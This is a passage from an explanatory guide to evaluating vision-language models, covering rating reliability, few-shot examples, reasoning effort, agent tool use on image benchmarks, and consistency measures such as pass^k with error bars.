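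Noise in the human ratings limits how high the correlation can go. If $\rho$ is the reliability of the human average, a model that perfectly predicted the average rating of a very large panel would have an expected correlation of only $\sqrt{\rho}$. Orwig and Beaty report a reliability of .66 for the AI-generated images. If that figure describes the average of the three raters, the ceiling is about .81, so the correlation of .68 should be compared with .81 rather than 1.

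The last row of the table gives a reason for caution about the sketch results. Orwig and Beaty used a simple filter to measure how much of each picture consists of edges, and this measure correlated .64 with human ratings. Only Gemini 3 Flash did better. People tend to find elaborate drawings more creative, so a program that only measured the amount of drawing would look like a good judge. After Orwig and Beaty controlled for edges, Gemini's correlation was still .56, and the lowest of any model was .17. Gemini's ratings therefore reflected more than the amount of detail, though other simple cues may explain some of the remaining correlation.

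The correlation within each set also doesn't show differences in how strictly people and models use the scale, since adding a point to every rating leaves it unchanged. On average, people rated the sketches higher than the AI-generated images (2.95 against 2.39), while every model rated them lower (averages of 1.79 to 2.19 for the sketches and 2.67 to 3.63 for the images). Different people rated the two sets under different instructions, so the sets aren't strictly comparable, but someone who used these models to shortlist entries from a mixed collection would probably favour the AI-generated ones.

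Three of the models could also write out their reasoning before rating. This did not improve their agreement with people; the largest gain was .012, and Qwen 3.6 Plus lost about .07 on both sets. Orwig and Beaty then removed all digits from the reasoning and had a text-only model guess the rating from the remaining text. Its guesses correlated .82 with the actual ratings, which they take as evidence that the reasoning was more than a justification added afterwards. But a good justification would match the rating just as well, so the result shows only that the reasoning and the rating are consistent.

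Good agreement on creativity does not extend to every subjective judgment. *Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models for Classroom Engagement Recognition* (2026) tested how well four models judge how engaged students look. Their agreement with the reference ratings was close to random, they used too few of the categories, and small changes to the prompt had large effects. Results on image quality are mixed. Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2026), in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, found that people easily judge separate aspects of a generated image, but models have much more trouble with some of them, such as whether a body is anatomically correct, and a single overall score can hide this weakness.

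### Learning the scale or the ranking

Examples can correct a model's use of the scale without improving its judgment. In *AI Judges in Design*, Edwards, Tehranchi and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI models rate about 875 sketches of milk frothers from 1 to 6. Some of the models first received nine rated examples as text descriptions, because adding the pictures had not helped in a pilot. The table gives the creativity results from one run, compared with each of two experts.

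| Who rated the sketches | Average error, in points | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The other expert | 1.26 | .21 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 2.04 and 1.83 | .11 and .18 |
| GPT-4o, nine examples | 1.40 and 1.18 | .10 and .19 |
| o3, nine examples | 1.29 and 1.08 | .16 and .26 |

With examples, GPT-4o's average error fell by more than half a point, but it ranked the sketches no better than it had without them. Its average rating had been almost two points away from the experts', and with examples it was within about half a point. The version with examples also received a text description of each new sketch, which may account for some of the improvement.

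o3, a 2025 reasoning model, came closer to one expert than the other expert did. Edwards and colleagues describe this as exceeding expert agreement, which is correct but less impressive than it sounds, since the two experts barely agreed with each other. One of their tests shows how little "equivalent" can mean. It checks only whether average ratings are within a point, and a trained novice passed it with a rank correlation of −.02. An evaluator should therefore report the error and the ranking separately, with the agreement between people next to both.

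### Choosing the examples

The best number of examples depends on the task and the model. In their pilot, Edwards and colleagues tried 1 to 20 examples and did best with 9. Accuracy on MeerLICHT changed little between 6 and 15 examples, while Gemini 2.0 Flash often did best on NeWT with 1 to 3. It is sensible to try 0, 3, 10 and 30 examples on spare items, then fix the number before the main test.

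The balance of classes among the examples can shift a model's answers. Showing it eight tumours and two normal images, for instance, may teach it that tumours are common. Equal numbers are a reasonable default. For ratings, the examples should cover the whole scale, as they did in the milk-frother study. Stoppa and colleagues used nine artefacts and six real events for MeerLICHT and kept this mix in all five new sets, so their repeat analysis does not show whether another mix would change the result.

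The order of the examples can matter because models may give more weight to the last ones. The published MeerLICHT list has all the artefacts first and all the real events last. If the prompt used that order, it may have encouraged the model to answer "real". Shuffling the examples separately for each test item prevents any one order from affecting the whole score.

Good accuracy with examples doesn't show what the model learned from them. Suppose a specialist sorts puddle outlines into "spilled" and "dripped", and a model does well after seeing ten of each. The model may have learned the specialist's distinction from the examples, known it already, or copied the label of whichever example looked most similar. Changing the examples while keeping the test items fixed can help separate these explanations.

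| Change | How to read the result |
|---|---|
| Remove the examples but keep the instructions | If accuracy stays the same, the model did not need the examples |
| Give the examples random labels | If accuracy stays the same, the examples helped only with the answer format, or not at all |
| Swap "spilled" and "dripped" in every example | If the answers swap too, the model is following the labels instead of what it knew before |
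| Use more "spilled" examples, or put them last | If "spilled" answers become more common, the model is partly following frequency or order |
| Test outlines whose most similar example has the other label | If accuracy collapses, the model is probably copying labels from lookalikes |

The last test best shows whether the model learned a rule or copied the label of a similar example, but it requires a measure of similarity. The evaluator can use a vision encoder to measure it, and can also use the encoder as a baseline by giving each test outline the label of its nearest example. If the vision-language model scores 80% and this baseline scores 79%, the model may have learned nothing beyond resemblance. A score of 80% against 55% would be stronger evidence of a learned rule, especially if the model also did well on outlines unlike any of the examples.

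## Setting reasoning effort and allowing image tools

Two evaluators can give the same model the same puddle sheet and prompt but run different tests if one allows only a little reasoning and the other lets the model reason for thousands of tokens, enlarge panel C and write a program to measure the outlines.

Higher reasoning effort lets the model write more text before it answers. It can refer back to the image tokens as it writes, but it gets no new ones, so it still can't see a dent that disappeared when the service resized the picture. Cropping and zooming can recover the dent, because software cuts a piece out of the original file, enlarges it and sends it through the vision encoder, which produces many more image tokens for that piece than it did the first time. A program can also bypass the encoder by reading the pixel values directly and returning a number.

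A model uses these tools through a harness, a program that carries out the model's commands, returns the results and repeats this until the model gives its answer. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A model working this way is often called an agent, and its score depends on the harness, software and limits as well as the model. *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 161 questions about scientific images in two harnesses. It scored 49.1% in Codex and 40.4% in OpenCode, compared with 26.5% when it answered in a single call without tools.

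### Humanity's Sixth Sense

In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models on questions that people find easy, then varied the reasoning effort, the number of video frames and the tools. Annotators wrote 3,466 tasks, each with an image or video, a question, a reference answer and a rubric listing what a correct answer must state. Three rounds of review reduced these to 1,164, then 559, and finally 522 tasks (288 images and 234 videos). The reviewers rejected questions that could be answered from a sharp crop, that needed special knowledge or on which people disagreed.

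The remaining questions are about things the picture only implies. One is whether a car would fit between two parked ones, another is why a person stops running after a bus, and a third is whether the "T" of a Wal-Mart sign would land on a stop sign if it fell straight down.

The models answered in their own words. Claude Opus 5 graded the answers against the rubric without seeing the picture, and an answer counted only if it met every criterion. Judges from OpenAI and Google ranked a sample of five models in the same order, so the order doesn't seem to depend on the choice of judge.

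| Score in % | All tasks | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.1 | 94.1 | 91.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.6 | 55.6 | 51.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46.6 | 45.5 | 47.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.6 | 51.3 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41.6 | 47.2 | 34.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra, blind | 6.6 | 2.4 | 11.7 |

The human score comes from twenty annotators answering questions that had already passed a check for agreement among people, so it doesn't measure how often people agree about everyday scenes in general. Some reference answers depend on how one reads the question. GPT-6 Astra answered that two more books would not fit in a gap on a shelf, but the reference answer is that they would if someone pushed the other books together. The high human score suggests that such cases are rare, and they could hardly explain a difference of almost 40 points.

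In the blind control, GPT-6 Astra got only 4 of the 522 tasks right on all three attempts and 67 right at least once. Most of its successes were on questions with two possible answers. The model was instructed not to guess if it lacked information, so its 6.6% score is probably lower than it could get by guessing. Even so, few of the answers can be worked out from the wording of the questions alone.

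### More reasoning on the same picture

Guo and colleagues ran three models at every reasoning effort setting they offered. Going from the lowest to the highest raised GPT-6 Astra's score by about 11 points, Claude Opus 5.5's by 6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash's by 3, if one weights the published gains by the number of tasks. The effect varied a great deal between kinds of question, as these results for GPT-6 Astra show:

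| Kind of question (accuracy in %) | Tasks | Low | Medium | High | Extra high | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened earlier | 50 | 50 | 48 | 64 | 50 | 56 |
| What fits or works together | 41 | 39 | 41 | 44 | 49 | 56 |
| What someone thinks or intends | 51 | 29 | 31 | 37 | 39 | 45 |
| What the scene is like from another viewpoint | 50 | 28 | 30 | 40 | 46 | 44 |
| What someone or something can reach | 27 | 22 | 22 | 26 | 22 | 22 |

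Guo and colleagues conclude from the 14-point drop in the first row that performance does not depend mainly on explicit deliberation. The drop amounts to seven tasks, each tried once. If rerunning the same setting would switch a quarter of the answers between right and wrong, the standard deviation of such a difference would be about seven points. The three models' results include 99 comparisons between adjacent settings, so chance could easily produce a few drops of this size.

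The overall trend is more reliable. GPT-6 Astra ended higher than it started on ten of the eleven kinds of question and unchanged on the other, so more reasoning probably helps this model. The other two models gained less, and Gemini ended lower on three kinds. Reasoning can also hurt performance on a purely visual comparison, as it did when Shahgir and colleagues had a small model reason about squiggles.

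The name of a setting is a poor guide to how much a model reasons. Gemini 3.8 Flash used an average of 10,407 reasoning tokens per task at "high", its top setting, while GPT-6 Astra used 2,896 at its maximum. Evaluators who set every model to "high" therefore don't give them equal amounts of reasoning, and should report the token counts as well as the setting.

### More frames from the same video

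Videos add another setting, the number of frames, because many models receive a video as a series of still images. Guo and colleagues sampled two frames per second up to a cap. When a clip was long enough to exceed the cap, they spaced the maximum number of frames evenly across it. For the longest clip, which lasts 28 minutes, a cap of 500 means one frame every 3.4 seconds, and a cap of 10 means one every 2.8 minutes.

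| Accuracy on videos in % | 10 frames | 100 frames | 500 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.8 | 45.3 | 51.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30.3 | 32.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 23.1 | 29.1 | 31.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 18.8 | 28.6 | 27.4 |

Each score is uncertain by about six points, and GPT-6 Astra is the only model whose intervals at 10 and 500 frames do not overlap. Ten frames seem to be too few, but the benefit of going beyond 100 is less certain. In the main test, Kimi K3 received at most 100 frames and GLM-5.3 Flash at most 60, while GPT-6 Astra received up to 500, so part of the difference in their video scores may come from these unequal caps.

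### What a closer look repaired

Guo and colleagues then ran four models as agents on 388 of the tasks. In the table, "gained" is the number of tasks that a model got wrong in a single call but right as an agent, and "lost" is the reverse.

| Model and harness | Single call | Agent | Gained / lost | Reasoning tokens per task | Median steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 30.8% | 51.3% | 112 / 30 | 43,764 | 72 |
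| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 41.2% | 57.7% | 96 / 30 | 42,237 | 57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 28.4% | 35.8% | 63 / 33 | 6,541 | 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 54.4% | 59.3% | 53 / 28 | 2,040 | 14 |

The scores rose by 16.5 to 20.5 points with Claude Code and by 4.9 to 7.5 with Codex. GPT-6 Astra's smaller room to improve doesn't explain the difference, because Claude Code also removed a larger share of its models' errors (28% to 30%, compared with 10% to 11% for Codex). This does not show that Claude Code is the better harness, because the two harnesses ran different models and used very different amounts of reasoning. The models in Claude Code used 12 to 14 times as many reasoning tokens as in a single call, compared with one to two times as many in Codex.

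Every agent also failed about 30 tasks that the model had solved in a single call. Some of these results would have changed on a rerun too, since the same model often gives different answers to the same question. Repeating the single call would show how many results change for this reason.

Claude Opus 5 sorted the failures by cause, using the question, the reference answer and the model's answer. The labels are therefore estimates, but the pattern is fairly clear:

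| Main cause of failure, four models together | Single call | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object, person or role | 181 | 147 |
| Missed the decisive detail | 154 | 110 |
| Wrong size, distance or fit | 137 | 105 |
| Wrong direction of facing | 117 | 93 |
| Wrong motion or order of events | 83 | 52 |
| Took overlap in the picture for alignment in space | 102 | 101 |
| Wrong line of sight | 22 | 27 |

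An agent can find a detail that a model misses in a single call. GPT-6 Astra was asked what a man in a film of about twenty minutes notices that makes him approach a couple. In a single call, it answered incorrectly that the woman was looking at him through opera glasses. As an agent in Codex, it arranged timestamped frames on a sheet, found the right ten seconds, enlarged those frames, and saw that the woman had dropped her handkerchief.

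The agent succeeded partly by making better use of the same evidence and partly by using tools to see frames that a single call would miss. At 500 frames, a single call gets one frame every 2.4 seconds of a twenty-minute film, but the agent could extract frames at any rate and looked at this scene at two per second. Tools also helped with still images, where Claude Opus 5 gained 24.3 points, so extra frames can't fully explain the gains from tools.

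### Why depth errors remained

Enlarging a photograph does not reveal how far away things are. In the simplest model of a camera, a point $X$ to the side, $Y$ up and $Z$ away from the lens appears in the picture at

$$x = f\,\frac{X}{Z}, \qquad y = f\,\frac{Y}{Z},$$

where $f$ is a constant of the camera. A point twice as far to the side, twice as high and twice as far away lands on the same pixel. Cropping and enlarging only turns $x$ into $s(x - x_0)$, where $s$ is the enlargement and $x_0$ the edge of the crop. The distance $Z$ appears nowhere in this step, so a crop is just as ambiguous as the original. Shadows, familiar sizes and objects that hide one another are clues to depth, but the model still has to interpret them.

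One of the lost tasks asks where a light bulb that appears above a bald man in red glasses would land if it fell. The answer is behind him, because the bulb isn't lighting his face. Claude Opus 5 got this right in all three single calls. As an agent, it enlarged the bulb and the head, calculated the bulb's centre from pixel values, drew a red vertical line down the picture and concluded that the bulb would land on his head. It noted that the bulb might hang half a metre behind him, but dismissed the possibility. It had measured the bulb's position in the picture precisely, but that position doesn't determine where the bulb is in the room.

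The agents corrected 24% of the original depth errors but made new ones, so the total hardly changed. Gains were smallest on questions about what someone can reach (4.8 points) and largest on questions about patterns (30.9 points), although the patterns figure is based on only 17 tasks.

### When code replaces the visual judgment

Code helps most when a simple calculation can give the answer. To count dark blobs on a light background, a program can turn every pixel black or white at a brightness threshold, group black pixels that touch and count the groups. The puddle sheet is just as easy to solve this way. A program can rotate the reference outline step by step, lay it over each candidate and compute the overlap

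$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

which divides the area the two shapes share by the area they cover together. An exact copy scores close to 1 at the right angle. A model that writes this program has solved the puzzle, but the result is evidence of programming skill, not of an ability to compare outlines by eye.

*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) shows how much this depends on the task. The best model without tools solved 10.6% of the exam's 85 items, while Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code solved 50.6%. The three agents did best on items where they could crop a template and measure it. On items that require following a sequence through the picture, Fable 5 solved 10 of 25, GPT-5.5 in Codex solved one, and none of the agents solved any item that involved counting tangled loops.

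Tools don't always help, even on problems that seem to need them. *VTC-Bench* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) has 680 problems built around image operations such as rotating, sharpening and finding edges. Using code raised the accuracy of Gemini 3 Pro from 44.4% to 51.2%, but lowered that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, from 38.1% to 36.0%. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 54% to 74% on reading damaged text but fell from 42% to 36% on counting. Scale, a data company, found similar results for other 2025 models. On its test, OpenAI's o3 made 16,116 tool calls and did worse than GPT-5, which made 10,212.

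A model may also request a crop and make little use of it. Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, trained two copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model from 2025, on solutions that use tools. One copy received the crops it requested, and the other received only a line of text in place of each crop. Their average scores on six tests were 69.8% with the crops and 71.2% without. Shao and colleagues conclude that the useful part is the text of the request, in which the model works out where to look and what to look for.

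That conclusion needs a qualification, because the original model averaged 73.9% on the same tests when it answered directly. Tool use did not improve on that score, so there was no overall gain for the crops to explain. Crops clearly can matter when a service shrinks a large photograph, as Vohra and Xu's tiling results showed. The experiment is more useful as a control that other evaluators can copy. If a model does as well with a placeholder as with the crop, any gain from tool use did not come from seeing the image in more detail.

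### Scientific images

The VIALS questions cover images that biologists use at work, such as gels, cell counts and maps of DNA rings. Lau and colleagues first ran the models without tools and then as agents that could crop, measure and run code but could not go online. From their published costs per attempt, one can also calculate what each additional correct answer cost:

| Model and harness | Without tools | With tools | Extra cost per extra correct answer |
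|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, OpenCode | 24.4%, $0.065 | 65.8%, $0.917 | $2.06 |
| Kimi K3, OpenCode | 20.9%, $0.239 | 64.2%, $0.676 | $1.01 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, OpenCode | 26.5%, $0.007 | 60.7%, $0.374 | $1.07 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 26.5%, $0.037 | 49.1%, $0.271 | $1.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenCode | 26.5%, $0.037 | 40.4%, $0.155 | $0.85 |
| GLM-4.6V, OpenCode | 10.8%, $0.003 | 7.0%, $0.011 | No gain |

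These gains are much larger than those on Humanity's Sixth Sense, probably because a scientific image often contains the answer in measurable form. Lau and colleagues take the gains as evidence that the models had much of the necessary knowledge but could not apply it just by looking at the images. But the agents also used 10 to 432 times as many tokens, so some of the gain may come from longer reasoning. A run without tools but with a similar number of tokens would help separate the effect of the tools from that of longer reasoning.

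They also argue that a competent model should manage without tools because scientists can simply look at the image. But their own experts took an average of 16 minutes per task, including writing a justification. Compared with that much expert time, a dollar or two for an extra correct answer is cheap, unless a scientist has to check every answer anyway. Someone probably should check them, because the best agent is wrong about a third of the time.

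Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, repeated the test with newer models in *VIALS-AA* (2026). Every model had code and image tools in the company's own harness and tried each of the 161 tasks three times. A task counted as solved only if all three answers were right, which is stricter than the average accuracy in the table above. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 103 tasks (64%), and GPT-6 Astra solved 101, a difference too small to show which is better.

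Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59%, although Sonnet made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $0.06 per task, while Claude Opus 5.5 cost about 30 times as much and scored 61%. Costs across all the models ranged from $0.02 per task for GPT-6 Luna to $1.77 for Grok 4.7.

One task asks for the molecular weight of a faint protein spot on a gel, read from a scale at the side. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the picture once and gave the right range, 40 to 50 kilodaltons (kDa), in six turns. Claude Sonnet 5.5 took 18 turns to reach the same answer. It measured the marks on the scale and calculated about 48.7 kDa for the spot and 53 kDa for the printed label beside it. Grok 4.7 took 27 turns and viewed 20 images but gave the wrong range, 50 to 70 kDa, apparently because it had measured the label instead of the spot.

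Since every model had tools, VIALS-AA does not show how much the tools contributed. Without tools, the older models in Lau and colleagues' study solved fewer than 17% of the tasks on all three attempts. The difference between that and 64% reflects both newer models and tools.

### Reporting runs with and without tools

The headline score should come from the run that matches the claim. To test whether a model can judge unfamiliar shapes by eye, the evaluator should turn tools off, fix the reasoning effort and make sure the model receives the image at full size. To test what a customer gets from a product, the evaluator should allow tools. In either case, the evaluator should keep the two scores separate. Comparing one model with tools to another without them is of little use.

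Running both versions is most important when code could calculate the answer, as with the puddle sheet or ConceptARC's coloured grids. It also helps explain why a model fails. A large gain from cropping suggests that the model missed details, while no gain on questions about depth suggests that more cropping would waste money. A single run without tools may be enough for a quick comparison of many models on items without fine detail.

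The net gain doesn't show how often tools made answers worse. *Beacon* (2026) measures gains and harms separately, based on five attempts at each problem. Tool-Gain is the share of all attempts in which the model used a tool and solved a problem that is hard for it without tools. Tool-Harm is the share of all attempts in which it used a tool and failed a problem that is easy for it without tools.

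Suppose a model makes 500 attempts at 100 puddle sheets. If it uses tools and succeeds in 90 attempts at hard sheets, Tool-Gain is 90/500, or 0.18. If it uses tools and fails in 25 attempts at easy sheets, Tool-Harm is 25/500, or 0.05. The tools did not necessarily cause these successes and failures, since a model sometimes solves a hard sheet or fails an easy one without them.

The evaluator should publish the harness and its version, the available tools, the reasoning effort, the tokens used, the cost and any limit on steps. The step limit can matter a lot. Scale Labs allows 20 tool calls per task on Scale's test, where human solutions typically need fewer than five. The Claude Code runs on Humanity's Sixth Sense had a median of 57 to 72 steps, so a similar limit would probably have cut most of them short and removed some of their gain.

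## Scoring repeated attempts and small variants

A model can solve a puddle sheet on one attempt and miss it on the next, because software picks each word of the answer partly at random. It can also solve one sheet and miss another that differs only in the order of its panels. A single attempt at each sheet can't show how often either happens. Even so, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that many researchers give only single-attempt accuracy, too often measured in just one run.

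### pass@k and pass^k

If a model gets $k$ attempts at one sheet, pass@k is the probability that at least one attempt is correct, and pass^k is the probability that all are. pass@k suits work such as programming, where tests can identify an attempt that works. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of AI agents in jobs like customer service, introduced pass^k for work that has to be done correctly every time.

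An evaluator who runs $n$ attempts and finds $c$ of them correct can estimate both:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ attempts out of $n$. With six attempts and one miss, there are 15 ways to choose four attempts, and five of them avoid the miss, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 1/3. pass@4 is 1, because every choice of four attempts includes at least one success. Raising the accuracy to the fourth power gives a higher value for pass^4, (5/6)⁴ = 0.48. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains that this shortcut overestimates pass^4 on average, since it can count the same attempt more than once.

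The same calculation works for a family of related items. Take four puddle sheets with the same outlines, where the evaluator has reordered the panels, rotated the shapes or changed the colours. The model tries each sheet six times, and family pass^4 is the product of the four pass^4 values:

| Misses in 24 attempts | Mean accuracy | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1 |
| One | 95.8% | 1/3 |
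| Two, on different sheets | 91.7% | 1/9 |
| Two, on the same sheet | 91.7% | 1/15 |
| Three, on the same sheet | 87.5% | 0 |

A single miss leaves the mean accuracy at 95.8% but cuts the estimated chance of four correct attempts on every sheet to one in three. That estimate is very rough for one family. A model that gets each sheet right 23 times out of 24 in the long run would get all 16 attempts right about 51% of the time, and the estimate is reliably close to that value only when the evaluator averages many families.

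*Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on banking work, adds that pass^k predicts how new attempts will go only if the attempts are independent and the set-up stays fixed. An unannounced model update, like the one in the telescope study, changes the set-up.

### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues built Humanity's First Exam, released in November 2026, around such families. They started from social-media posts that showed new models making silly mistakes, and used a pilot set of 500 questions to define 23 narrow skills, such as counting objects or following an arrow. They wrote new questions for each skill. Each question had to be easy to explain, solvable without special knowledge, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. At least one model also had to have failed it. This produced 321 questions.

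Each question needed four variants that at least one model also got wrong, and the team produced these for 315 questions. The human check and the audit reduced these to 136 families. The team then dropped one variant from each family, choosing one that the audit had flagged or, if there was none, a redundant one that models passed most often. That left 544 questions, four per family. Of these, 58% include a picture, and most of the pictures come from Google's Gemini image generator.

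A model that fails one variant may have failed a different question, not a rewording of the same one. In one published family, the questions all test reading colours off letters, but each has its own picture and asks about different letters. They ask for the colour of the second letter of each word, the third letter, every vowel, and the second consonant.

The team ran 18 models zero-shot, with no tools and no system prompt (standing instructions given before the question), and sampled six answers per question. The table shows percentage scores for eight of the models at their highest reasoning effort.

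| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.9 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 98.4 | 95.8 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 97.9 | 95.6 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 98.0 | 94.9 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 97.0 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 95.3 | 91.5 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 94.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 |
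| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8 | 85.4 | 60.9 | 25.6 |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. Family pass@4, the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts across a family, was between 98.5% and 100% for every model. Kelly and colleagues conclude from this comparison that the models rarely lack the underlying ability and that most failures come from using it inconsistently.

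The first three columns don't support that conclusion for the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Its pass@4 and pass^4 are only 0.4 points apart, so extra attempts rarely change its result. It solves nearly all the questions every time and fails about 11 of the 544 almost every time. These consistent failures don't show up in family pass@4, because one correct answer to any of the four questions is enough for full marks. By contrast, GPT-6 Luna has a gap of 24.5 points, so it is inconsistent. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 comes from questions that a model failed on all six attempts.

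Different models also tend to fail the same questions. In families where at least three models failed, the most-failed question accounted for 61% of the wrong attempts on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures had fallen on a random question in the family. Either something about those questions is hard for models, or the audit missed a flaw in them.

### Mostly visual mistakes

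The team had Claude Fable 5.2 classify one failed answer for each combination of model and question. It attributed 73% of these answers to errors of visual perception. The largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). A second judge, Gemini 4 Carbon, put the share of perception errors at 72%. Only 58% of the questions include pictures, so picture questions must have gone wrong at least about twice as often as text questions.

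Many of the errors were small. Claude classified 40% of the failed answers as off by one or wrong in a single element, while Gemini classified 32% that way. In 16% of cases, the object was partly hidden or overlapped another, such as keys bunched on a ring. Crowding similarly made familiar circles hard to count in BlindTest.

More reasoning helped little on these questions. The table compares family pass^4 at low effort and at each model's highest effort setting, separately for questions about symbols and arithmetic and questions about pictures.

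| Family pass^4 in % | Symbols, low | Symbols, highest | Vision, low | Vision, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.1 | 97.5 | 66.8 | 69.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 57.2 | 98.3 | 83.7 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 95.8 | 97.5 | 81.8 | 77.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43.9 | 85.3 | 35.9 | 55.7 |

Gemini 4 Carbon gained 42.4 points on symbolic questions and 3.1 on visual ones. The visual gain is indistinguishable from zero, because a score on the 51 vision families is uncertain by about 12 points. Vision scores still had plenty of room to improve, so ceiling effects don't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that writing out the steps lets a model catch a mistake in sorting a list but doesn't give a model without tools a closer look at the picture. Claude Sonnet 5.5 is an exception, since it gained nearly 20 points on vision.

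Unlike the models, people did better on vision than on symbols and arithmetic. They got 84% of the vision questions right and 76% of the others in the set of 315 candidate questions. On the final questions, the models scored 83% on vision and 98% on symbols. Across 19 narrower skills, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. The two groups answered different sets of questions, so only the order of the skills is comparable. The human errors were often clerical. People worked without calculators or copy-and-paste, and three out of four left out or added a letter when listing the capitals in a sentence.

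How hard people find a question is a poor guide to how hard it will be for a model. Among the final questions, the ones that all four people solved were no easier for the models than the ones that only three solved (89% against 93%).

### Sixteen right answers

One objection to family pass^4 is that it makes small error rates look large. If a model's errors are independent, it gets all 16 answers right 85% of the time at 99% accuracy, and only 44% of the time at 95% accuracy. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points on family pass^4, and much of that increase comes from requiring 16 correct answers instead of one.

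The actual scores did not fall nearly as far as independent errors would predict:

| Model | Single try | All 16 right, if errors were independent | Measured family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 1% | 25.6% |

This happens because errors are concentrated on a few hard questions, so most families have none. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) makes the general point that hidden differences in difficulty raise all-correct scores above what independent errors predict. Repeating a question makes the test almost no harder for GPT-6.2 Astra, so the requirement is closer to four right answers than to 16 (0.978⁴ is 91.5%).

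Kelly and colleagues accept that the gaps widen by design. They argue that automated and time-sensitive work needs a model that succeeds every time, and that people reasonably expect this on elementary tasks. A company that runs the same easy check thousands of times a day cares about the failures, which are easy to overlook when the score is in the high nineties.

That is a good reason to pay attention to failures, but it doesn't require this particular measure. The plain error rates of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are 2.2% and 8.8%, already a fourfold difference. Ranking the 18 models by single-try accuracy would swap only two neighbouring pairs. On this test, family pass^4 mostly widens the gaps between scores, and requiring 16 correct answers is a choice. With eight variants per family, every model would score lower without having changed.

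pass^k tells an evaluator more when models with similar accuracy differ in consistency. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a test of audit tasks without a visual focus, Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded on 29% and 28% of single attempts. The share of tasks they got right eight times out of eight was 0% for Kimi and 18% for Gemini. Gemini could do a small set of the tasks dependably, while Kimi succeeded now and then on many. A buyer would want to know that, and single-try accuracy hides it completely.

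The human comparison also needs care because nobody tested people on 16 attempts at a family. People averaged 90.8% on the first question of each final family. If each answer independently had that chance of being correct, a person would get all 16 right only 21% of the time. People's errors would cluster too, so the real figure is probably higher, but there is no reason to assume it would be 100%.

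*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) measures dependability another way, by finding the hardest set of questions on which a model still scores 100%, after cleaning the answer keys. This method would suit the puddle generator, because the evaluator could raise the number of dents step by step and report the number at which the model starts to make mistakes. That result is easier to understand than a product of four probabilities.

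### How many items are enough

A score from a limited number of items is uncertain even if everything else about the test is sound. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error with every score. For items marked right or wrong, with accuracy $a$ on $n$ unrelated items, the 95% margin is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

| Items | Margin at 60% accuracy | Margin at 95% accuracy |
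|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.6 points | ±4.3 points |
| 250 | ±6.1 | ±2.7 |
| 500 | ±4.3 | ±1.9 |
| 1,000 | ±3.0 | ±1.4 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many items. The formula fails at the extremes because it gives a perfect score a margin of zero. Kelly and colleagues instead used the Wilson interval for their family pass@4 scores. This interval gives a score of 100% on 136 families a lower limit of 97.3%.

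Repeated attempts are not extra items. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts each, and the average success rate was 48%. Treating the 400 results as 400 separate items gave a standard error of 2.5 points, but the correct figure was 7.3, because the test still covered only 20 tasks. If $M$ is the number of items, $N$ the number of attempts at each, and $\rho$ the chance of success on an item, the variance of the average is

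$$\frac{1}{M}\left(\operatorname{Var}(\rho) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\rho(1-\rho)]}{N}\right).$$

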